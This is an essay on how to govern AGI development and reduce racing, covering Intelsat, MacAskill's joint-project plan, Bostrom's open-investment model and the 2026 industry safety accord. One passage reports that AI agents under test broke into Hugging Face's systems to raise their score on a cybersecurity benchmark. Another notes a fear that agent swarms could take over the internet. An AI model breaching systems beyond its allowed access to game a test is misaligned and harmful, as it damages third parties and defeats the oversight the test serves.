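MacAskill and Hadshar count Intelsat as a success because it kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade and no ally built a competing global system. It is doubtful how much of this was due to sharing, since no ally could have built a competing system in 1964. Europe's first communications satellite flew in 1974, on an American rocket, and Europe's first successful launcher did not fly until 1979.

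The United States also used its control of launches to protect Intelsat. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, which Walt Rostow issued for President Johnson in 1967, allowed the government to refuse technology and launches for any satellite system that conflicted with the single global one. That same year, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, France and West Germany agreed to build a satellite called Symphonie outside Intelsat. They asked NASA to launch it, but NASA would do so only if the satellite was experimental. They turned to a European rocket, which failed, and then accepted the American terms.

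The episode ended up hurting the United States. Hubert Curien, who headed the French space agency and later the European one, says in Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* that Symphonie helped bring about the decision to build Ariane, a European launcher. Ariane later won most of the world's commercial launch business. Europe had other reasons to build it, including French distrust of American leadership. But these countries already owned part of Intelsat and received a share of its income, and they still wanted the launch capability that the Americans had kept to themselves.

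The Soviet Union, the only country that might soon have built a rival system, stayed out. The United States first suggested talks to the Soviets in February 1963, and they accepted a year later. A State Department lawyer then advised holding the talks in June 1964, when the deal with the Europeans would be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". In Geneva, the Soviet delegates objected to American majority control, to a quota formula that counted telephone calls but gave little weight to television, and to the power the founders would have over later members' terms. The formula would probably have given the Soviets a small quota, because most of their long-distance traffic was domestic.

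The Soviet Union proposed its own organization, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it with its allies in 1971, but it stayed small. Gleason, an American official who testified to Congress in 1997, described Intelsat as a counterweight to Soviet dominance in space technology. By that account, Intelsat was one of the ways the United States competed in the space race, so it was unlikely to end that race. Its history also doesn't show whether sharing makes developers more careful, because a rushed satellite programme put little at risk besides its own budget.

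The monopoly weakened from the 1970s, first through national satellites and then regional ones. *INTELSAT* (Levy, 1975) already described how a single global agency had given way to several organizations. In 1984, President Reagan decided that more competition was in the national interest. Undersea fibre-optic cables soon took much of the telephone traffic. According to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, Intelsat's managers came to think that governments made decisions too slowly for a fast-changing market. Intelsat became a private company in July 2001, with more than 200 shareholders from over 145 countries, according to the announcement carried by SpaceNews.

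### "Intelsat for AGI"

People who want governments to build AGI together often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a useful addition because AGI, like satellite communication, will probably have mostly commercial uses. They conclude from Intelsat that a joint project should start with a few allies, sign an interim deal quickly, and give the United States most of the votes while requiring allied consent for the biggest decisions. They argue only that this is a feasible way to run a joint project, not that a joint project is the right approach.

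They also list differences between AGI and satellite communications. The benefits of AGI could be much larger, which might make agreement easier because even a small share would be worth a great deal. AGI's military uses matter more, which makes sharing harder. The United States also needs its allies more than it did in 1964, since it relies on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. This gives the allies bargaining power, though it could also lead them to hold out for better terms.

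MacAskill turned this into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and the founders and other investors would own it in these proportions:

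| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

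Under the second condition, companies that buy shares would not get votes, which could give the United States a two-thirds majority by itself. If companies bought the whole 23% and the count left those shares out, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. Only the founders' separate consent would then restrain it.

Members would agree not to train AI above a set amount of computing power outside the project without the project's approval, and to accept checks that the new model could do little to automate AI research. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which summarizes Forethought's other work on the plan, explains that the limits should fall on the most dangerous abilities and leave companies free to develop helpful ones. This would also give companies less reason to oppose the project.

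A monopoly would let the project slow down at critical moments, and MacAskill thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. But he wants the project to first get decisively ahead of everyone else by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the ability to stop and start is worth it.

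### Paying outsiders not to race

Countries outside the project could still share in its gains. To be in good standing, a country would have to verifiably refrain from large training runs and from attacking members. In return, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, permission to trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Outsiders not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill intends this to discourage outsiders from stealing models, cutting corners on safety or threatening the project.

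The profit share alone looks too small to do that for China. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would receive roughly 0.9% of the profits. If the project earned $5 trillion a year, the figure in the windfall clause's main example, China would get about $45 billion, or roughly $30 per person. It could buy a larger share by joining. Without that, most of the incentive would have to come from the loss of trade and the promise about sovereignty, and the trade penalty would be weak against a country able to build advanced AI for itself.

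The promise about sovereignty addresses a fear that money can't, but it has the usual commitment problem, since China would have to stop first.

The other founders face a similar problem with the United States, which could seize the project once it has succeeded, and the plan offers them more than a promise. Half of the data centres would be on American soil and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and split them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders. These measures come closer to Fearon's solution than a share of the profits does, because they limit the leading country's power in advance. However, the switches would have to keep working inside a country that wanted to disable them.

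### Objections and doubts

With more countries involved, spies have more places to look. MacAskill concedes that this could make security harder than in a purely American project, though he expects governments to protect the models better than private companies would. He proposes keeping the founding group small, demanding very strong security and splitting up the models. More members could then join with more limited access.

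China's absence is harder to answer, because a project without China could still be in a race. In Gan's model, the threshold for accepting a month's delay is 0.25% for a monopoly. One equal rival would raise it to about 4.3%, roughly half the figure for three racing companies, if a head start matters as much as it did among those three. MacAskill relies on the project having a large lead to close the gap with a monopoly.

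He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. China could join later, and he leaves Taiwan out as well to make that more likely. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. A project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China, but MacAskill thinks such a project is less feasible, would give more ground to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council. Others have proposed a joint American-Chinese laboratory, or letting foreigners buy shares in private AI companies.

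Critics may also worry that bureaucracy could let a competitor catch up or lead to careless mistakes. Forethought replies that the allies would have a say in only a few decisions, while the United States ran the project from day to day. Early Intelsat was designed the same way, and it worked quickly. But the project offers less protection against the United States if that country can do more alone.

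That trade-off matters because a single AGI project would concentrate enormous power. MacAskill argues that several democracies would demand checks on each other and are less likely to slide into dictatorship than one country acting alone. His draft treaty would also forbid an AI loyal to any one country or person. But he admits that well-regulated private companies might spread power more widely, which is among his main hesitations, along with bureaucracy and the novelty of the arrangement. He calls his support for the plan tentative, expects many of the details to be wrong, and doesn't currently plan to continue the research.

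The plan also borrows Intelsat's use of temporary rules, which may not suit AGI. Members would negotiate permanent rules within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. In 1964, everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept a weak position at first, expecting to bargain from a stronger one later. With AGI, the lead might grow instead. By the time the permanent talks began, the United States might no longer need Dutch machines or Japanese materials, and its partners would have little left to bargain with except the switches.

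## Letting rivals buy shares: the open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies build AGI under the laws of their home country, while people, funds and governments everywhere are free to buy shares in them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote the main formal model of AI racing, thinks countries could get their stake in AGI this way. A foreigner can buy shares in a listed company in minutes, while governments could spend years negotiating a jointly owned AGI project. He describes the model as roughly the existing system with improvements, and doesn't claim to be strongly convinced of it.

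### What foreign owners would get

In the fullest version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", lists its shares and sells them as widely as possible. Even strategic rivals of the United States could buy them, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. All shares would earn profits but carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to founders. The extra votes are one of the few benefits in the proposal that depend on how a country behaves.

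The American government would regulate the company and could stop it from releasing an unsafe product or training a stronger model, so the company and the government would each have a veto. In return, the government would promise not to nationalize the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

Bostrom also describes a version with several companies and doesn't choose between the two, although the choice matters a lot for racing. In the one-company version, the government could let AGI Corp buy its competitors or restrict their access to chips, so the company could pause without a domestic rival overtaking it. But that benefit comes from the monopoly, which a government could create without selling shares abroad. With several companies, the race would continue unless the owners restrained it.

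The model would spread the gains more widely than an American government project, though not by much. Such a project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people, so even if all Americans benefited equally, it would score about 0.96 on the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives.

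### "On the margin"

Bostrom makes only a small claim about racing. He writes that, "on the margin", welcoming rivals as investors "may also reduce their willingness to engage in a risky race to AGI".

He concedes that a rival such as China may build its own AGI even if it owns a large part of the American companies and trusts the United States to respect its property. Advanced AI could help with military planning, drones and hacking, and a large enough gap in economic growth would probably become a gap in military power. The United States might also refuse to sell its best systems abroad, in which case a foreign shareholder could earn money from AGI without being able to use it.

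Bostrom argues for the model by comparing it with the likely alternatives. If the American government or a closely held private company built AGI, China would have the same reasons to race and no share of the profits. Open investment would give China some income and some votes, and individual members of its elite a personal interest in the American company's success. Bostrom says this is "certainly not enough" to make rivals abandon their own projects today, but it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

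He can imagine shares being decisive if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk to humanity's survival. Even a great power might then slow down on its own and rely on the project it partly owned. Its main reason would be fear of disaster, but owning shares would mean it gave up less by stopping.

Bostrom also thinks shares might reassure people more than forecasts of abundance do, because shareholders can watch the price rise. If AI brings riches on the scale Eric Drexler imagines, even a tiny indirect holding would satisfy most personal wants, but a forecast of that wealth may not calm anyone during the race.

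### What a fifth of the leader is worth

Suppose the winner of a race earns 100. A rival company that loses gets nothing, and a rival state that loses also becomes less secure, which it considers as bad as losing 60. The table shows how much worse losing is than winning for each rival, with and without a 20% stake in the leader.

| What the rival owns and expects | Gap for a rival company | Gap for a rival state |
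|---|---|---|
| No shares | 100 | 160 |
| 20% of the leader, certain to keep it | 80 | 140 |
| 20% of the leader, with an even chance of keeping it | 90 | 150 |
| 20% of the leader, certain to lose it | 100 | 160 |

A secure stake closes a fifth of the gap for the company but only an eighth for the state, because dividends don't make the state safer. American corporate tax further reduces the stake's value. At the federal rate of 21%, a 20% owner would receive $15.80 of every $100 in profit. Bostrom acknowledges that tax is a reason for other countries to prefer an arrangement like Intelsat.

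Shares also affect the two sides differently. In the earlier Tullock contest, two equal rivals each spend 25 to win a prize of 100. If one of them owns a fraction *σ* of the other, it gains only (1 − *σ*) of the prize by winning, so it spends (1 − *σ*) times as much as the leader. The leader spends

*V*(1 − *σ*)/(2 − *σ*)²

where *V* is the prize. With a 20% stake, the rival cuts its spending from 25 to 19.8, while the leader still spends 24.7. The leader's managers have as much to gain per share as before, so they hardly slow down. The contest becomes about 11% cheaper overall, and the rival accepts a lower chance of winning.

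### Would the shares survive a crisis?

A rival has to expect to keep its shares after the leader has won, when the leader's government would have the most power to take them. Bostrom argues that American property law offers better protection than a treaty. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States agreed in writing to keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. But Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. The Constitution, however, requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and Bostrom notes that foreign owners can sue.

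One of his own examples shows how slowly compensation can arrive. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, after promising them the land by treaty, and the Supreme Court awarded them about $100 million in 1980. A state that lost its AI shares during a military crisis could not wait that long for compensation.

Bostrom also acknowledges that emergency laws let the American government freeze foreign assets. The largest recent freeze came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Western governments immobilized about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it held in Europe. Russia remained the legal owner but could not use the money. In 2024, the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from the income on the frozen assets.

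This partly supports Bostrom, because for years governments hesitated to confiscate the assets themselves, even from a country waging a war of conquest. But a frozen share pays its owner no dividends and can't be sold, so it would be useless to a rival during the crisis it feared. At Anthropic's November 2026 listing price, 20% of the company would have cost about $300 billion, as much as Russia lost access to. A Chinese official weighing such a purchase would surely think of that precedent.

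Russia's assets in the West didn't keep it from invading either. It had left roughly half its reserves within reach of Western governments, though it may not have expected them to freeze a central bank's money. Many rich Russians also owned houses, yachts and companies in the West, but these Russians didn't stop the war. That casts doubt on the idea that investors among a rival country's elite would restrain their government.

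Bostrom suggests stronger protections, much like those in MacAskill's plan for a joint project. Data centres would be spread over several countries, and foreign governments acting together could switch off the American ones. But a government that already worries about letting foreigners buy the shares would be hard to persuade to accept these protections.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can block a foreigner from buying control of an American company, and sometimes even a significant minority stake. It can also limit a foreign investor's votes and access to information. Since January 2025, American rules have also barred Americans from investing in some Chinese AI companies. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* adds that China limits foreign investment and has a good deal of control over its own companies. The United States and China, the two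 countries whose race matters most, are therefore among the least likely to let each other buy large stakes.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objected that the American government could not credibly guarantee anything under President Trump. Bostrom answered that investors still trust the country's basic financial promises, since foreigners buy plenty of American assets and yields on long-term government bonds are not high by historical standards. The reader replied that he invests in American assets without having any faith in the United States. A bondholder who gets nervous can usually sell, but a rival that relied on its shares as a reason to stop racing would have to trust the government's guarantee for as long as it stayed behind.

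The government would have another reason to protect the shares if it owned some itself. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI had offered the American government a stake. A government stake might reassure investors who fear punitive taxes, but it could also worry foreign investors. Bostrom regards a special government share with a veto as a mild form of nationalization.

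### Profit without votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing shows how far one AI company has separated profit from control. The company filed its plans on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Before that, ordinary investors could not invest in it directly.

Investors can now buy Class A shares in Anthropic, which have one vote each. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. The share earns no profit but carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so the Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9%, however many exist. The filing warns buyers that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders'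 share has a majority of the vote for the other three.

A foreign government that bought Class A shares would therefore get a share of the profits but no real say in what Anthropic builds. Bostrom would ideally distribute both widely, including to foreign governments.

Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, or about $110 billion in total. These pledges don't reduce their control, because a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. That vote ends only if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

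Like a windfall clause, the pledge shrinks the personal fortune a founder would gain by winning, and it benefits a rival only if the rival likes the causes it funds. But a founder who kept 20% would still have $4 billion, and probably cares about more than money. The pledge also doesn't apply to the other investors, who own most of the company.

### Do companies with the same owners compete less?

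Two of those investors, Amazon and Google, also build AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Economists have argued for years over whether companies compete less when they share owners. When one airline takes passengers from another, an investor who owns shares in both gains much less than someone who owns shares only in the first, because the first airline's profits come partly from the second's losses. The investor in both would do better if both airlines kept their fares high.

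José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested this in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), using American airline fares from 2001 to 2014. The same large fund managers owned shares in several competing airlines. Fares tended to rise on routes where the overlap between owners grew, and the economists estimated that common ownership made tickets 3% to 7% more expensive on the average route. To check whether the overlap caused the increase, they looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. BlackRock presumably didn't make the purchase because of fares on particular routes, but it increased the overlap much more on some routes than on others, and fares rose more on those routes.

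Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed the result in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The measure of overlap combines each airline's ownership with its share of the passengers on a route. They found that the link with fares came from the passenger shares, not the ownership. That link is hard to interpret because passenger shares and fares affect each other, and both respond to changes in demand. The estimates also depend on how economists treat airlines in bankruptcy, when shareholders have little control.

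Common ownership may soften competition a little, then, but the best-known evidence for this is in doubt. That evidence is also about prices, and AI companies with common owners might charge customers more while still training new models just as fast.

### Investors with money on several racers

After Anthropic's listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If Google loses the race to Anthropic, it still earns a share of the winnings. In the contest model, a 13.4% stake cuts the owner's spending from 25 to 21.5 and total spending by about 7%. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes such stakes as hedges on the technology companies' own AI work.

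Anthropic has no matching reason to compete less hard with Google. Google's and Amazon's Class N shares have no votes, so unlike the airlines' investors, the two companies can't use their shares to influence how hard Anthropic competes. Their contracts with Anthropic could give them influence, but Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that having these contracts doesn't show they have used them to put pressure on the company.

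The contracts reward Anthropic for growing. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, and Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google and Amazon had invested about $51 billion in Anthropic by the time it listed, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than four times as much, at least $231 billion, on their services over the following decade.

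Unlike the airlines' fund managers, investors that also sell computing power have a reason to want a faster race. Suppose an investor owns 10% of each of two rivals, which each spend 25 competing for a prize of 100. Their combined profit is 50, so the investor gets 5. If both cut their spending to 10, the investor gets 8. But if the investor also sells them everything they buy and keeps half the price as profit, it makes 30 in total when they race and 18 when they slow down.

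Nvidia is in roughly this position. It sells chips to most leading developers and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale at the time of the listing. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, bought shares in the same sale. Sharing these investors has not made OpenAI and Anthropic friendly. Murgia (2026) writes in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the deep division between them has produced a race toward ever more powerful models.

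So far, the investors' money seems to have done much more to finance the race than to slow it. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and private sale and plans to spend part of it on computing power. It has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. Anthropic might have raised the money from other investors if its suppliers had refused to invest, but it would have spent that money on computing too.

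A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested that foreign governments could avoid financing the race so directly by buying shares only from existing shareholders, so that none of the money reaches the company. That would work for small purchases, but a government trying to buy 20% of Anthropic would push up the share price, and the company could then raise more money from each new share it sold.

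### Rewarding the people who raised the risk

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, objects that open global investment would reward the wrong people. Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk of human extinction. When the company listed its shares, it was worth about 1,500 times as much. Dai thinks that founders and early investors in AGI companies have made the world more dangerous, and that Bostrom's model would make their enormous gains seem legitimate.

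Bostrom replied that these people invested their time and money under the existing rules, and argued for a presumption against confiscating the proceeds afterwards. Capitalism rarely ties financial rewards to whether someone has raised or lowered the risk of extinction, and he thinks praise and blame may be better responses to such behavior. He would accept higher taxes on extreme gains, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, but taxes close to 100% would amount to confiscation and defeat the model's purpose.

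This answers the charge of unfairness better than the worry about incentives. Secure property rights reassure foreign investors, but they also lead future founders to expect that whoever wins can keep the prize. A tax announced in advance would reduce that prize without breaking a promise to anyone, but it would also reduce foreign shareholders' returns and so weaken their reason to stay out of the race.

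Another commenter warned that owning part of an AI company gives the owner a financial reason not to criticize the company or support rules that would lower its value. Bostrom wants powerful people to own shares so that they will defend the company against expropriation, but they might also defend it against a limit on how fast it develops AI. If a government owned 20% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and a mandatory pause cut the share price by 10%, the government would lose $30 billion.

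## AI companies in 2026: safety agreements without a limit on speed

While investors were financing a faster race, the heads of the leading American AI companies were saying they would prefer to slow down. By early December 2026, they had signed a joint agreement on safety controls, but they had not agreed to limit how fast any company developed AI or to share the leader's gains with the runner-up.

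### From a staff letter to a White House accord

In January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this exchange and examines what coordination would take.

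In June, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Then AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its training for a time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace itself so that society could adapt.

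In late July, employees of several leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to Fortune (2026), it said that the world lacked the tools to pace progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter did not say how much anyone should slow down. More than 1,300 people had signed it by September.

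On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and Amodei feared that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support the same day.

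The agreement that followed left out the limits on pace. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of each model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

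### Amodei's November plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would bind every frontier company. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

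Anthropic adopted a weaker version itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successor, and it moved the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates of these effects from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that supplied several of Gan's inputs. The group estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. A 14-day wait throughout the final stretch of development would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone it by about two months.

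Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause followed by an attempt at an international deal. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's basic strategy, which is to compete at the frontier so that its safety practices spread to other companies. He thinks that competing also encourages the others to race, and that the practices are still far from adequate.

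Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but the rise is consistent with Lifland's estimate that the delay would set Anthropic's progress back by only a few days.

None of these measures would pay a company for finishing second, so they would leave the prize gap almost unchanged. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes Amodei's June plan to share AI's gains with the public, which included wage insurance and possibly a basic income or an investment account for everyone. That money would go to workers and citizens rather than to the losing company, so it would narrow the gap between rivals only if a tax on the winner funded it. The waiting period wouldn't change what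 the winner receives, but it might reduce the value of a head start, because a leader couldn't immediately use its best model to extend its lead.

### How delay buys safety in Gan's model

Gan applied his model of three racing companies to the accord. In the model, the final stretch of development takes 18 months when the companies race. A common rule would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

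Each company divides its computing power between research on stronger models, safety research, which gets a fixed 5%, and customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does, and stronger models make research more productive, so cutting the share for model research delays a company less than one might expect. A company that halves this share from 50% to 25% finishes in 22 months instead of 18. The common rule allows a share of only 0.06%, but by the end of the 69 months each company has almost 3,000 times as much computing power as it started with.

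Danger comes partly from having a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one whose behaviour nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. A slower company is exposed to each model for longer but knows more about safety when it builds the next one, and in Gan's main case the added knowledge outweighs the added exposure. If companies learned nothing about safety over time, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

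Two forces push the companies to go faster than the common rule. Each company counts only a third of the danger it adds (the hazard externality), and each is competing for the commercial prize. Each month of head start raises a company's odds of winning the prize against any one rival by about 8%. A company that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals therefore has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three finish together.

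### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan compares the two forces by removing each from the model in turn. The table shows the results for his main case and for a less dangerous one, in which racing carries a 25% risk.

| | Main case | Less dangerous case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk when companies race | 75% | 25% |
| Risk without the contest | 12% | About 10% |
| Risk without the hazard externality | 33% | About 8% |
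| Risk under a common rule, with neither | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the main case, a common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. The contest seems to account for nearly all of this reduction (63 points) if Gan removes it first, but for only 27 points if he removes the externality first. The order matters because a company that counts a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to every reason to hurry, including the prize. Neither order is more correct, so Gan also reports the average.

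These percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He took the three companies and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project scenario behind the 75%, but the size of the prize, half of the industry's total value, is his own assumption. Fitting the model to a chosen racing speed determines only the product of two quantities, the prize's share of the value and the importance of a head start. A prize half as large would therefore produce the same race if a head start were twice as important.

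To estimate the effect of a different prize, he has to hold the importance of a head start fixed. Halving the prize then cuts the risk to 49%. With a prize worth three quarters of the industry's value, the companies put everything except the safety share into research, and the risk rises to 81%. Halving the importance of a head start has the same effect as halving the prize, so a measure that helped customers switch to a company that arrives later could slow the race as much as a large transfer of profits.

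Sharing would also do less if racing were less dangerous. When racing carries a 15% risk, removing the contest first closes only 35% of the gap. Below about 12%, it closes none, because the risk is so low that impatience and the externality alone make the companies hurry. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe, although those estimates, unlike Gan's, don't assume such a fast final stretch. Executives who privately agree with the surveys might race even if they had nothing to win from each other.

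### Restraint by one company, and audits for all

If one of the three companies adopts the common rule's pace by itself, its rivals cut research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is a large benefit from one company's decision, but only 27% of the benefit if the rule bound all three. The restrained company would also be much less likely to win the prize. Anthropic's six-week delay is a far smaller sacrifice for the company, and Lifland estimates that it achieves far less.

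A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the common pace would not hold in the model, because each would gain by speeding up again. The accord does not include such a promise. Its audits might lead companies to do more safety research, so Gan tests the effect of every company raising its safety share from 5% to 25%. The risk falls only from 75% to 54%, because the companies offset part of the extra safety by putting all their remaining computing power into research. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1%.

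A more modest common rule, one that could delay the finish by no more than a year, would still lower the risk to 47%, slightly below the 49% that comes from halving the prize. In his September essay, Amodei hopes for about that much extra time. He thinks that spending another year or two on making models safe before they reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

### If every company published its findings

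In Gan's model, the companies would also slow to their pace under the common rule if each immediately published everything it learned about making models stronger, because none of them could then get ahead.

Publication also removes the externality. A company that keeps its research private gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner but counts only a third of the added danger. When all three companies work from the same published findings, one company's extra effort advances the shared frontier by only a third as much. This reduces the company's benefit in the same proportion as the danger it counts, so it weighs the two as the whole industry would.

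Real companies could not easily meet these conditions. If a company waited a few months to publish, it would have a head start for that time, and part of the contest would return. It could also keep its best ideas secret while publishing the rest. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, and a company or government that feared those rivals would have a strong reason to stop publishing. Gan also assumes that the companies would be worth as much in total after giving away their research, which their investors would surely doubt.

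### Watching a rival and responding

In Gan's model, each company chooses one speed at the start and never reacts to the others. In two models by Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, companies can react to each other, and this sometimes lets them restrain each other without a rule.

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. Progress makes a company more profitable, but it may also destroy both companies. Suppose another month of development raises a company's future profits by 2% if its rival has stopped, and by 1% if its rival advances too. A single owner of both companies would stop once the monthly risk of disaster reached 1%. Competing companies may continue until the risk reaches 2%, when a company would gain nothing by continuing even if its rival had already stopped. If each can immediately see the other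 stop, neither continues past that point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will too.

Fudenberg and Koh don't consider sharing, but if the two companies in this example pooled their profits, neither could gain at the other's expense, and both would stop by the time the risk reached 1%.

The result no longer holds when companies can't readily observe each other. If they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Each company may also suspect that its rival is reckless enough never to stop. In that case, if trust is low, both race until disaster, even though each would rather stop if the other did. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or never. Faster detection can even make matters worse at first, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

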